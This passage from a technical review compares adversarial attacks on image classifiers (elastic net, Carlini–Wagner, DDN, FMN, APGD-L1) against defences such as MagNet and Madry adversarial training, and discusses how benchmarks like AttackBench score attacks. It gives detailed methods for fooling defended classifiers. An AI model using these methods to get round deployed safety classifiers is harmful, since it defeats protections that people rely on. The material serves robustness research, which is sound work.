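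Lu and colleagues also report the best result over many values of κ and β and both decision rules. An attacker who did not know about MagNet would have no way to choose among these settings. On MNIST, the success rate stayed between 80% and 90% for β between 0.01 and 0.1. But at β = 0.001, the value Chen and colleagues had preferred, it was 46% with the elastic net rule and 70% with the L1 rule.

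Like Chen and colleagues, Lu and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the thresholding step. Their reported distances cannot show whether this is right. For the strongest MNIST attack, they give a mean L1 distance of 0.433 and a mean L2 distance of 2.803, which is impossible because the L1 distance is never smaller than the L2 distance. They also use the published, unscaled threshold, so their values of β understate the L1 weight.

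Lu and colleagues tried Meng's suggestions for strengthening MagNet. Adding the two probability-based detectors to the MNIST version cut the elastic net attack's best success rate from 90% to 56%, and the Carlini–Wagner attack's to under 4%. Much of the original weakness on MNIST therefore came from relying on copying errors alone. Giving the autoencoders 256 filters per layer instead of 3 improved the defence against the Carlini–Wagner attack but made it slightly worse against the elastic net attack, whose success rate rose to 94% on both datasets. With both changes on MNIST, the elastic net attack still succeeded 66% of the time at β = 0.1, but only 2% at β = 0.001 with the elastic net rule.

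## An adversarially trained digit classifier tested with the elastic net attack

Adversarial training, unlike detectors and input filters, changes the classifier itself by training it on adversarial examples with their correct labels. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an MNIST network this way, and it withstood years of attacks within a stated limit. The elastic net attack fooled the same network by exceeding that limit. Whether this counts as breaking the defense depends on what the network's makers had claimed.

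### The network and its limit

Mądry and colleagues treat training as one optimisation inside another:

minimise over θ the average of max J(θ, x+δ, y), where δ ranges over S

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, J is the cross-entropy of the correct label y, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. For MNIST, S contains every change that moves each pixel by at most 0.3. The inner maximization is an attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. If the loss stays low enough at the inner maximum, no change in S fools the network.

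Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a real network, so they approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), the iterated gradient sign method started from a random point within the limit. Training used 40 steps of size 0.01. To check the approximation, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

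The network has two convolutional layers and one large fully connected layer. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that it classifies 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and 89.3% under the paper's strongest attack, 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts. The same design with ordinary training fell to 6.4% under a single gradient sign step. A 40-step PGD attack left the adversarially trained network with 94.0% accuracy when it used the Carlini–Wagner margin loss, and 93.2% when it used cross-entropy. Both runs kept changes within the 0.3 limit, whereas the full Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

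In June 2017 the group opened a public contest, described in *mnist challenge* (2017), by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues. They released the training code and the architecture but kept the weights secret, and invited anyone to submit altered test images with no pixel changed by more than 0.3. The best transfer attack lowered the network's accuracy to 92.76%. After they published the weights that October, PGD with 50 restarts lowered it to 89.62%. The best entry before the contest closed in May 2022 lowered it to 88.00%, a gain of only 1.6 percentage points from almost four years of new attacks. These results don't prove that the network is robust, but defensive distillation and MagNet have no comparable record.

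### What happened without the limit

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Breaking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (later retitled "Attacking ..."), dropped the 0.3 rule. They made their examples to fool three undefended networks together, because they expected that an image fooling all three would probably fool a fourth. They then tested the images on the defended network without using its gradients.

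They attacked 1,000 random test images. For the elastic net attack they tried β from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² and κ from 10 to 70, and for PGD they tried limits ε from 0.1 to 1. The largest β, 10⁻², worked best. The missing step size in the published algorithm makes this β equivalent to an L1 weight of about 1 at the start of a run. The table gives success rates and the mean L1, L2 and L∞ distances of the successful examples. The PGD rows use the best ε for each task.

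| Attack | Targeted success | L1 / L2 / L∞ | Untargeted success | L1 / L2 / L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 68.5% | 188 / 8.9 / 0.60 | 99.9% | 271 / 13.3 / 0.80 |
| PGD, no random start | 75.1% | 145 / 7.4 / 0.92 | 99.8% | 199 / 10.7 / 0.90 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2, κ = 10 | 1.1% | 34 / 2.5 / 0.55 | 4.9% | 23 / 1.7 / 0.42 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2, κ = 30 | 69.4% | 68 / 4.9 / 0.87 | 71.3% | 51 / 3.7 / 0.76 |
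| Carlini–Wagner L2, κ = 50 | 92.9% | 117 / 8.0 / 0.99 | 99.1% | 79 / 5.6 / 0.94 |
| Elastic net, κ = 10 | 27.4% | 26 / 3.2 / 0.88 | 39.9% | 19 / 2.6 / 0.80 |
| Elastic net, κ = 30 | 85.8% | 50 / 5.2 / 1.00 | 94.5% | 34 / 4.2 / 0.97 |
| Elastic net, κ = 50 | 98.5% | 93 / 7.7 / 1.00 | 99.6% | 58 / 5.8 / 1.00 |

PGD's near-perfect untargeted score is uninformative because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can fool any classifier by turning the image a uniform grey.

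The untargeted elastic net result at κ = 30 is much better evidence. The attack succeeded on 94.5% of images, with a mean L2 length of 4.2, below the length of about 5 at which Papernot and McDaniel saw digits begin to change. The results at κ = 50 are above that length, and the targeted result at κ = 30 is slightly above it.

At κ = 50, hardly any of the elastic net attack's advantage comes from the L1 penalty. The targeted attack succeeded 98.7%, 98.6% and 98.5% of the time as β rose from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻², so its lead over the Carlini–Wagner attack's 92.9% probably comes from the solver. As in the distillation experiment, the Carlini–Wagner attack had only 1,000 steps per run.

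At κ = 10, raising β over the same range increased targeted success from 1.4% to 27.4%. It also increased the L2 length of the changes from 2.4 to 3.2, but an attacker can also get longer changes by raising κ. Interpolating between the κ = 10 and κ = 30 results for β = 10⁻⁴ gives almost the same success rate, about 26%, at an L2 length of 3.2, but with an L1 distance of about 44, compared with 26 for the larger β. So the L1 penalty seems to reduce the L1 distance for the same L2 length and rate of transfer. This is a rough estimate, since the distances are averages over successful examples only.

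The defended network's first layer may explain why a few large changes get through. Mądry and colleagues found that training had left only three of its 32 filters in use, each with a single nonzero weight. The layer therefore outputs three copies of the image with everything below some brightness set to zero. This removes faint changes to black pixels, however many there are, but a black pixel raised nearly to white passes through. The 1-bit filter in feature squeezing had the same weakness. At κ = 10, the largest change in an untargeted elastic net example averaged 0.80, compared with 0.42 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. The explanation fits these numbers, but none of these papers tested it directly.

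### Whether the examples refute the defence

These results do not refute what Mądry and colleagues claimed. They limited their paper to L∞ changes, described broader notions of similarity as an important direction for future research, and showed that accuracy on MNIST drops sharply just past 0.3. In every row of the table above, the mean largest change exceeds 0.3. Sharma and Chen also made examples on a single network, where the untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack at κ = 10 succeeded with a mean largest change of only 0.16. But it succeeded on only 1.8% of the images, and the network misclassifies 1.2% of unaltered digits.

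An L∞ guarantee also implies little about other distances. Robustness up to 0.3 in L∞ guarantees robustness only up to 0.3 in L1 and L2, because a larger change could be all in one pixel and exceed the L∞ limit. The network can withstand a change with an L1 distance of 235, in which all 784 pixels move by 0.3, and still fail on a different change with an L1 distance of 34.

Some of the paper's wording suggests a broader guarantee. Its abstract refers to "a concrete security guarantee that would protect against any adversary", but the formal definition covers only adversaries limited to perturbations in S, which is a large restriction to leave out of an abstract.

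Sharma and Chen answer that the restriction is unrealistic because L∞ is a poor measure of visible change. They support this with a few pictures and did not ask viewers to rate any images. On a handwritten 1, PGD's noise is obvious at ε = 0.3, and the example does not transfer. The elastic net attack, whose largest pixel change averages 0.8, leaves a clean-looking digit. They also compare elastic net examples at κ = 10, where 40% succeeded, with PGD examples at ε = 0.8, where nearly all did.

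The right test here seems to be whether a person would still read the same digit, not whether the changes are visible. A few white specks need not alter that reading any more than PGD's noise does. Sharma and Chen are right that the limit leaves out changes that anyone using a digit classifier would want it to ignore.

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) tested a different change in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*. They added the same amount to every pixel, which mostly lightens the background, and clipped the result to the valid range. People read such digits easily, but the network's accuracy fell badly once the shift went beyond 0.3. The researchers accept that the network behaves reasonably well within its "limited threat model" (its assumptions about what an attacker can do), but object that defenders often choose those assumptions arbitrarily.

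A more awkward problem for the defence is that its success inside the limit is partly due to MNIST itself. As with feature squeezing's 1-bit filter, a limit of 0.3 keeps nearly all MNIST pixels on their own side of the midpoint. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, report that rounding every pixel to black or white does almost as well as the adversarially trained network. Rounding cannot explain the gains on CIFAR-10, where the same kind of training gave 45.8% accuracy against changes of up to 8 grey levels per pixel, compared with 3.5% for the same architecture trained normally.

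Schott and colleagues also tested other distances, partly with an attack that needs no gradients. The attack adds black and white specks until the label changes, then restores pixels one at a time for as long as the label stays wrong. They first wrote that the smallest L0 and L2 changes needed to fool the network were no larger than for undefended networks. The conference version of *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* instead reports that the network is less robust than undefended ones in L0 and still highly susceptible in L2.

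In a revised version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues largely agree about L2. PGD had failed to fool the network even with an L2 budget of 4.5, which allows changes large enough to change which digit a person sees. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the output label, succeeded with much smaller changes. Mądry and colleagues suspect that the thresholds in the first layer mask the gradient, but they maintain that the network is still more robust in L2 than an ordinary one.

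Raising the limit does not solve the problem. Sharma and Chen retrained the network with limits from 0.1 to 1, and from 0.4 upwards its accuracy was 11.35% or 10.28%, even on unaltered digits. Those are the shares of ones and sevens in the MNIST test set, so each retrained network was giving every image the same label. No classifier could do better than guess with a limit above 0.5, but the result at 0.4 shows only that this training method failed.

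### Retraining on elastic net and Carlini–Wagner examples

One could instead train on the attacks that go outside the limit. Chen and colleagues tried a small version of this on MNIST. They took 1,000 training images, attacked each towards all nine wrong labels, added the 9,000 results to the training set with their correct labels, and retrained. They did this with each attack separately and with both together. They then attacked the retrained networks with random targets, and the table gives the mean L1 and L2 distances. The elastic net attack uses the L1 rule.

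| Examples added | Carlini–Wagner L2 attack | Elastic net attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 / 1.97 | 14.1 / 2.21 |
| Elastic net | 26.1 / 2.47 | 17.0 / 2.65 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 25.0 / 2.47 | 15.5 / 2.63 |
| Both | 27.3 / 2.51 | 16.8 / 2.66 |

Both attacks still succeeded every time, as expected, because neither limits the size of the perturbation. The distance between the original and adversarial images is therefore the better measure of robustness. Adding one set of adversarial examples to the training data raised these distances by 10 to 25%, and the retrained networks kept at least 99% accuracy on clean digits.

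Chen and colleagues conclude that L1-based examples complement adversarial training, but their evidence is thin. Adding both sets of examples barely improved on adding the better set alone, despite doubling the number of examples. It also slightly lowered the L1 distance the elastic net attack needed. Chen and colleagues fixed their examples in advance, whereas Mądry and colleagues attacked the current network at every training step.

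### Robustness to several distances at once

Robustness in L∞ can conflict with robustness in L1. Suppose one classifier reads a single pixel and changes its label when that pixel moves by 0.5. Another adds up 100 pixels and changes its label when the total moves by 10. The single-pixel classifier withstands any L∞ change below 0.5, but an L1 change of 0.5 can fool it. The adding classifier withstands any L1 change below 10, but moving every pixel by 0.1 can fool it. Training against L∞ favors relying on a few strong pixels, while training against L1 favors spreading the decision over many weak ones.

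The obvious remedy is to train against several distances at once. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues compared 20 defended CIFAR-10 networks, including one of this kind by Maini and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of images that some of these networks classified correctly under the largest set of attacks.

| Distance used in training | L1 budget 12 | L2 budget 0.5 | L∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
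| L∞ (best of twelve under L∞) | 9.5 | 70.1 | 67.9 |
| L∞, ResNet-18 | 4.4 | 65.3 | 57.4 |
| L2, ResNet-18 | 43.6 | 77.1 | 44.0 |
| L1 | 51.7 | 62.2 | 35.7 |
| L1, L2 and L∞ | 40.3 | 58.9 | 36.0 |
| L0 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 0.0 |

Sharma and Chen's result on digits is therefore close to the results on photographs, which involved much stronger defences and newer L1 attacks. Of the twelve networks trained against L∞ attacks, eleven kept between 51% and 68% accuracy under L∞ attacks, but none kept more than 15.4% under L1 attacks. The cleanest comparison is between the two ResNet-18 networks, which come from the same researchers. The one trained against L2 instead of L∞ was 13 points less accurate under L∞ attacks and 39 points more accurate under L1 attacks.

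The network trained on three distances at once gave more even results, but the ResNet-18 trained only against L2 beat it at all three budgets. The two networks also differ in other ways, so this does not show that training on several distances is pointless. Under L0, a distance neither network was trained on, the combined network ranked second of the 20 over the whole range of budgets, and the L2-trained ResNet-18 ranked fifth.

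All ten ImageNet networks were trained against L∞ attacks, but their accuracy under L1 attacks varied widely. Two of them had similar accuracy under an L∞ budget of 4/255, at 45.3% and 46.1%, but under an L1 budget of 40, one had 8.1% and the other 36.1%. The distance used in training is evidently not the only factor that affects accuracy under L1, and testing under L∞ alone would not have revealed this difference.

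## How close the two attacks come to the smallest possible change

The distances in the earlier sections are the sizes of changes that attacks found, and smaller changes may exist. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how much larger an attack's changes were than the smallest possible ones, using a network small enough for a program to prove the minimum. Researchers studying larger networks mostly have to compare attacks with one another.

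### Exact minima on a small network

Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex, a program that proves statements about ReLU networks. For a given image, target label and distance, Reluplex either finds a change within that distance that produces the label or proves that none exists. They used binary search to narrow down the smallest successful distance, starting from the length of the change that the Carlini–Wagner attack found and stopping when the remaining range was below 0.001.

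The network had fewer than 100 hidden units and classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. A second network had the same design but was trained adversarially. Each of ten digits was paired with all nine wrong labels, giving 90 searches for each network and distance. The attack used the L1 or L∞ distance in its objective, so these results do not cover the original L2 attack. The L1 version resembles the elastic net attack without its squared L2 term.

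The table includes only the searches that finished. Its last column is the mean of the individual searches' improvements, so it differs from the improvement calculated from the two mean distances.

| Network and distance | Searches finished | Attack's mean distance | Exact minimum | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
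| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Excluding the row with only six results, the attack came within about 12% of the minimum on average. But on the ordinary network, the searches that finished were mostly those with small changes. The attack's mean L∞ distance was 0.042 over the 38 searches that finished, compared with 0.063 over all 90. The gap is unknown for the harder cases because those searches didn't finish.

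Some results were also much worse than the averages suggest. In many instances the exact minimum was 30 or 40% smaller than the attack's result, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. When the researchers started the descent a small step towards the true minimum, it reached that minimum. Starting from random points did not help much, which suggests that the random restarts Carlini and Wagner recommend may not fix the problem.

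Despite these errors, the attack alone would have given a nearly correct estimate of how much the defence helped. On the 35 L∞ searches that finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the mean distance found by the attack from 0.042 to 0.18 and the mean true minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, both by a factor of slightly more than four.

Reluplex handled networks of a few hundred units at most, and the L1 distance added one more ReLU for each of the 784 pixels, which probably explains why so few L1 searches finished. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, calls Reluplex slow and unsuited to large networks but notes that later exact methods are more efficient. Verifiers now handle far larger networks, so it should be possible to repeat the comparison on more realistic ones.

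### Replacing the search for c

The full L2 attack spends most of its time searching for c. Several later attacks do the whole job in one run.

Rony and colleagues removed the distance term altogether in their Decoupled Direction and Norm attack (DDN). It keeps the altered image on a sphere around the original and adjusts the radius as it goes:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy and rescale it to a set length, so that very small or large gradients do no harm.
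2. Move the change in that direction.
3. If the previous image already fooled the network, shrink the radius by 5%. Otherwise, enlarge it by 5%.
4. Rescale the change to the new radius and clip the pixels to the valid range.

In the two-pixel example, the label changes once 3δ₁ + δ₂ reaches 1, and the first step points in the right direction, (3, 1). The radius starts at 1 and falls to 0.323 after 24 steps. The next reduction makes the radius too small to change the label, and from then on the attack alternates between success and failure. Each pair of steps multiplies the radius by 1.05 × 0.95, or 0.9975, so the successful radii fall to the true minimum, 0.316, by about step 40.

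The next table gives mean L2 distances for untargeted attacks. The last column averages the smallest change that any of DDN, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack found for each image.

| Network | Carlini–Wagner, full search | DDN, 1,000 steps | Shortest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.396 | 1.424 | 1.378 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 2.081 | 1.844 | 1.692 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.134 | 0.143 | 0.128 |
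| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.691 | 0.673 | 0.660 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 0.469 | 0.362 | – |

On the undefended MNIST network, the Carlini–Wagner changes were only 1% longer than the shortest known ones. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, they were 23% longer. On MNIST, the attack therefore gave a worse estimate of the smallest change for the defended network, where a good estimate matters most. With an L2 budget of 1.5, the Carlini–Wagner attack left that network with 73.0% accuracy, while the three attacks together left it with 67.3%. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner changes were about 5% longer than the shortest known ones with or without the defence. In the verified results, the attack also did no worse on the adversarially trained network, but those results covered a much smaller network and other distances.

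The gap was even larger on ImageNet, where the Carlini–Wagner changes were 30% longer than DDN's on an undefended network. For the hardest of 100 target labels, DDN's changes had a mean length of 1.22, compared with the 2.22 that Carlini and Wagner had reported on different photographs. DDN also took far less computation. On MNIST, it came within 5% of the full Carlini–Wagner search's result using 100 gradients per image, compared with about 54,000 for the full search.

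The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) extends the same idea to L0, L1 and L∞. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes it as two alternating steps. One moves the change towards a wrong label within the current size limit, and the other lowers that limit for as long as the image fools the network. The limit starts at infinity, so it doesn't restrict the first steps. In the original tests (*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, 2021), FMN consistently found smaller changes than other L0 and L1 attacks but only matched the other attacks in L2 and L∞, especially on defended networks.

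Another approach uses a weight like c, here called λ, and updates it during the run. In the two-pixel example, we can remove the cut-off from the margin loss so that it turns negative once the label has changed. For a given λ, the best change is (1.5λ, 0.5λ), and the loss there is 1 − 5λ. If each update adds a tenth of that loss to λ, λ goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175, and converges to 0.2, the smallest c that works. The original search took nine separate runs to approximate this value.

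ALMA (from *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*) and PDPGD (primal–dual proximal gradient descent) both follow this principle, but they update the weight before the pixels settle. For L1, PDPGD also uses a shrinkage-thresholding step, which makes it close to an elastic net attack that sets its weight automatically and has no squared L2 term.

### Projecting onto the L1 ball and the box together

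APGD-L1 is a fixed-budget attack. After each gradient step, it moves the change to the nearest point that satisfies both the L1 budget and the box constraint. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, give the formula for this kind of projection:

zᵢ = clip( sign(vᵢ) · max(|vᵢ| − λ, 0), lowest allowed change, highest allowed change )

Here v is the change after the gradient step. The formula has the same form as the elastic net attack's step, which also shrinks each change and then clips it. But the elastic net attack uses a preset threshold λ, while APGD-L1 solves for the smallest λ at which the clipped change fits the budget.

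Projecting onto the L1 budget and then clipping pixels to their valid range can leave part of the budget unused. Suppose the budget is 0.5 and the gradient step proposes raising two pixels by 0.5 and 0.4. The first pixel is at 0.9, so it can rise by only 0.1, while the second has plenty of room. Projecting onto the budget subtracts 0.2 from each change, giving (0.3, 0.2), and clipping then gives (0.1, 0.2), which leaves two fifths of the budget unused. The exact projection, which applies both limits together, gives (0.1, 0.4) and uses the whole budget.

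### How AttackBench scores an attack

New attacks usually look better than old ones in the papers that introduce them, partly because each paper uses its own networks, settings and running times. In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same conditions on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a selection of them on four ImageNet networks. They report 815 experiments, but their breakdown adds up to 650.

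All the attacks were untargeted, and each had at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. Each step of a simple attack takes one forward pass to compute the logits and one backward pass to compute the gradient, so a simple attack could run for at most 1,000 steps. For fixed-budget attacks, a search over ten budgets had to fit within the same 2,000 passes.

The optimality score compares areas under robustness–perturbation curves:

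score = (a·ε₀ − A) / (a·ε₀ − A*)

A is the area under the curve for the attack being scored, and A* is the area for an imaginary best attack, which uses the shortest change that any tested attack found for each image. ε₀ is the budget at which this best attack reduces accuracy to zero, and a is the accuracy on clean images. An attack that always matches the shortest known change scores 1, or 100%.

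An attack can score nearly 90% even if its changes are, on average, twice as long as the shortest known. Suppose a network classifies every clean image correctly, the shortest known changes have a mean length of 1, and the most robust image needs a change of 10. An attack whose mean length is 2, counting anything above 10 as 10, scores (10 − 2)/(10 − 1), or 89%. A single very robust image can therefore give a mediocre attack a high score. The score is also relative to the attacks in the comparison, so 100% does not prove that no shorter change exists.

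### Where the two attacks rank

The elastic net attack came fifth among the L1 attacks on both datasets. On ImageNet it scored 90.7%, while APGD, the best, scored 98%. The summary table lists its CIFAR-10 score as 70%, but that row's figures match the averages of ALMA's results in the appendix. The elastic net attack's own five scores average 72%, which still places it fifth, well below PDPGD's 93.2%.

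The paper gives no overall L2 score for the Carlini–Wagner attack, but its appendix gives the attack's results on each CIFAR-10 network. The table shows the rank of the attack's best version among 42 implementations. The elastic net column gives the scores for two software libraries, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART).

| CIFAR-10 network | Best L2 attack | Carlini–Wagner L2, best / worst version | Rank | Best L1 attack | Elastic net, Foolbox / ART |
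|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.9 | 96.0 / 65.3 | 16th | 97 | 82 / 73 |
| Certified defence | 88.7 | 60.3 / 44.0 | 22nd | 91 | 61 / 41 |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 98.0 | 95.2 / 44.8 | 9th | 94 | 48 / 57 |
| Gradient obfuscation | 95.8 | 79.0 / 58.0 | 14th | 93 | 83 / 38 |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 98.4 | 95.5 / 68.8 | 13th | 97 | 86 / 58 |

The best version of the L2 attack came within about three points of the leader on three of the five networks. It did much worse against the certified defence and gradient obfuscation. No library had the best version on every network, and the highest average for one library was about 82%, compared with 92.9% for DDN, which led the L2 ranking.

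The L∞ Carlini–Wagner attack averaged 62.5%, among the five worst L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. One of its two versions was the ART algorithm that only shares its name. The other, from the AdvLib library, scored 94.9% on one adversarially trained network and 0.6% on another. On the second, it fooled the network on every image but used only about 600 of its 2,000 passes and left the changes very large. The 0.6% score looks more like the result of a search that stopped too soon than of a general weakness in the method. None of the six L0 implementations was Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, so AttackBench does not rank it.

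### What the shared budget does to a slow attack

AttackBench's budget puts the original attacks at a disadvantage. The Carlini–Wagner attack's nine runs of 10,000 steps take 180,000 passes, and the budget covers about 1% of them. It covers 11% of the passes in the elastic net attack's nine runs of 1,000 steps. Cinà and colleagues shortened the Carlini–Wagner search to fit. If 1,000 steps are split among nine values of c, each run gets only about 110, which is too few for an attack that moves pixels slowly when they are near black or white.

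Rony and colleagues had already measured the effect of shortening the search. On ImageNet, the mean distance for untargeted Carlini–Wagner attacks was 0.469 with the full search and 1.58 with four runs of 25 steps. The AttackBench ranking therefore shows which attack to choose when time is limited, but not how small the Carlini–Wagner changes become with the full search.

More time would not close the whole gap, though, because the full search still did worse than 1,000 steps of DDN on ImageNet and on Mądry and colleagues' digit network. The optimiser may be part of the reason. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses Adam with a fixed step size, but Cinà and colleagues found that none of the attacks ranked first used a fixed step size, and only a few of the best used Adam or momentum. They also found that nearly all the top attacks normalise the gradient or use a linear projection of it, so that the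 length of a step does not depend on the gradient's size.

### One attack, several libraries

The elastic net attack scored 72% on CIFAR-10 with Foolbox and 53.3% with ART. The ART version made five backward passes for each forward pass and ran out of budget after about 334 steps. By then, it had fooled the network with gradient obfuscation on only 47% of the images. The Foolbox version fooled all five networks on every image, using fewer than 750 passes on average. It left most of its budget unused, so it might score higher with settings that used the rest.

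Some newer attacks' scores varied even more between implementations. APGD's L1 score on CIFAR-10 was 90.9% with the original code and 25.6% with ART. ART's version makes five random starts instead of one, so it used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet with the L2 distance, APGD scored 36.2% with the original code and 95.9% with AdvLib. The original code used cross-entropy, while AdvLib used a loss based on differences between logits, like Carlini and Wagner's.

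Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that testers should check an implementation before relying on it. Two versions of the same attack can differ more than two different attacks do. A low score for "the Carlini–Wagner attack" therefore means little unless the tester names the code and settings.

### Combining attacks in 2026

Even a strong attack misses the shortest change on some images, and another attack may find it. On undefended MNIST, DDN's changes were longer on average than the Carlini–Wagner attack's, but DDN found shorter ones for some images. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues used these differences between attacks to build ensembles of attacks that keep the shortest change any member finds.

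They chose from seven attacks: DDN, FMN, ALMA, PDPGD, a simpler relative of PDPGD called PDGD, an L0 attack called σ-zero, and a version of APGD they adapted to search for the smallest change. The pool did not include the elastic net attack or any Carlini–Wagner attack. Each attack could run without a target and towards the nine most likely wrong labels, and most could also start from five random points.

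A greedy procedure divided up the passes. At each stage it gave more to whichever attack would raise the combined optimality score most per extra pass. The procedure used 17 networks, and the researchers then tested the resulting ensembles on 13 others. These are the mean scores on the 13 new networks:

| Passes per image | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 97.8% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| 12,000 | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

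The L1 ensemble gained most from extra passes, which suggests L1 attacks have more room for improvement than L∞ attacks. At the usual L2 budgets, the largest ensemble lowered accuracy by 1.5 points more on average than AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks.

The decision to leave the two older attacks out of the pool was a judgement that the scores do not test. The scores measure how close an ensemble comes to the best result from the seven chosen attacks, so they cannot reveal a smaller change that only an outside attack would find. An attack's average rank is also a poor guide to its value in an ensemble. DDN led the L2 ranking in AttackBench, but the greedy procedure gave it no passes in any of the L2 ensembles.

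### Whether L1 attacks need large changes to single pixels

The elastic net attack reaches a small L1 distance by making large changes to a few pixel values. Shirian and colleagues asked in October 2026 whether L1 attacks need such concentrated changes to succeed. They tested the L1 attacks APGD-L1, FMN and SLIDE, but not the elastic net attack. For each attack, they fixed the L1 budget at 4 on CIFAR and 20 on ImageNet, then limited how much any single pixel value could change.

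They tested 18 combinations of attack and undefended network. For each, they looked for the tightest limit at which the attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate. This limit was never above 32 grey levels and sometimes as low as 2. At these limits, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their original success rate. The largest change to a pixel value fell by a median of 80%, and the effective number of changed values, estimated from the ratio of L1 to L2 distance, nearly tripled.

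The attack has to apply the limit during its search. On CIFAR-10, only 3.8% of finished FMN examples still fooled the network after being clipped to 16 levels. When FMN applied the same limit throughout its search, it succeeded 91.9% of the time, because the search can move the part of the change that clipping would discard to other pixels.

The smallest L1 changes can still be concentrated in a few pixels. In the two-pixel example, the smallest L1 change is (1/3, 0), with a distance of 0.333. If no pixel may change by more than 0.3, the smallest becomes (0.3, 0.1), with a distance of 0.4. An attacker with a budget of 0.4 can still succeed under this limit, but one with a budget of 0.35 no longer can. Even without a limit, attacks on the undefended networks succeeded on 64 to 97% of images, so they probably had budget to spare on many of those images.

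Under a limit of 32 levels, APGD-L1 kept 97% of its success against a network adversarially trained on L1 attacks. Against two networks trained on L∞ attacks, it kept less than 95% under every limit tested. This would make sense if those two networks withstand small changes to many pixels but not large changes to a few.

One result also shows how far a single L1 attack can fall short. In single runs of 100 steps on an ImageNet vision transformer, APGD-L1 succeeded on 63.5% of images without a limit and on 78.8% with a limit of 32 levels. Every change that obeys the limit is also allowed without it, so the unrestricted attack must have missed successful changes on at least 15% of the images. On another ImageNet network, with a limit of 64 levels, five runs narrowed the same kind of gap from 4 percentage points to 2.

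## How the attacks became a standard test of defences, and what is used now

Carlini and Wagner wrote that designers of a new defence should "at least check whether it can resist our attacks" before trusting it. Researchers did so, and the attacks still appear in many robustness tables. But between 2018 and 2020, a series of papers, several co-written by Carlini, showed that resisting an attack chosen in advance is poor evidence that a defence works.

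### Two tests for every new defence

Carlini and Wagner asked defenders to run two tests. The first is to attack the defended network directly with a powerful attack. The second is to make high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended network and show that they fail on the defended one. The second test doesn't need the defended network's gradients, so it can reveal when a defence only hides them, as distillation did.

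The transfer test doesn't limit how large the changes can be, so a result is informative only when reported with κ and the size of the changes. Examples made at κ = 0 rarely transfer, even to a distilled network. At a high enough κ, the changes can alter the digit itself, so no classifier can pass the test at every κ.

For the direct test, Carlini and Wagner told defenders to concentrate on L2, because a defence that blocks the L2 attack would also block the other two. This is true of the L0 attack by construction, because it starts by running the L2 attack and stops if that run finds no adversarial example. The L∞ attack doesn't run the L2 attack, but its threshold τ starts at 1, where the penalty on large changes is zero, so its first round only tries to lower the same margin loss. A defence that leaves the L2 attack with no usable gradient would probably block this round too.

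The argument covers only defences that stop the L2 attack from finding anything. Many defences instead make the smallest successful change longer, and the claim fails for those. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network withstands every L2 change up to 0.5. Moving all 3,072 pixel values by ε is a change of L2 length ε√3072, or about 55ε. The guarantee therefore covers uniform changes only up to ε = 0.009, or 2.3 grey levels, while the usual L∞ budget is 8 levels. The L2 guarantee gives no protection in L0, because turning one value from black to white is a change of length 1, which exceeds 0.5.

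Scionis and colleagues' comparison of two ResNet-18 networks supports this. The network trained against L2 did better than the other under L2 attacks and worse under L∞ attacks. Carlini and Wagner's advice also left out L1, which Chen and colleagues addressed with the elastic net attack.

### Free code and its copies

Carlini and Wagner released the code for all three attacks and for training their networks. They took their version of JSMA from CleverHans, a shared library that later included both the L2 attack and the elastic net attack. Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox also included both. A researcher with a new defence could then run either attack in a few lines of code, usually with the default settings.

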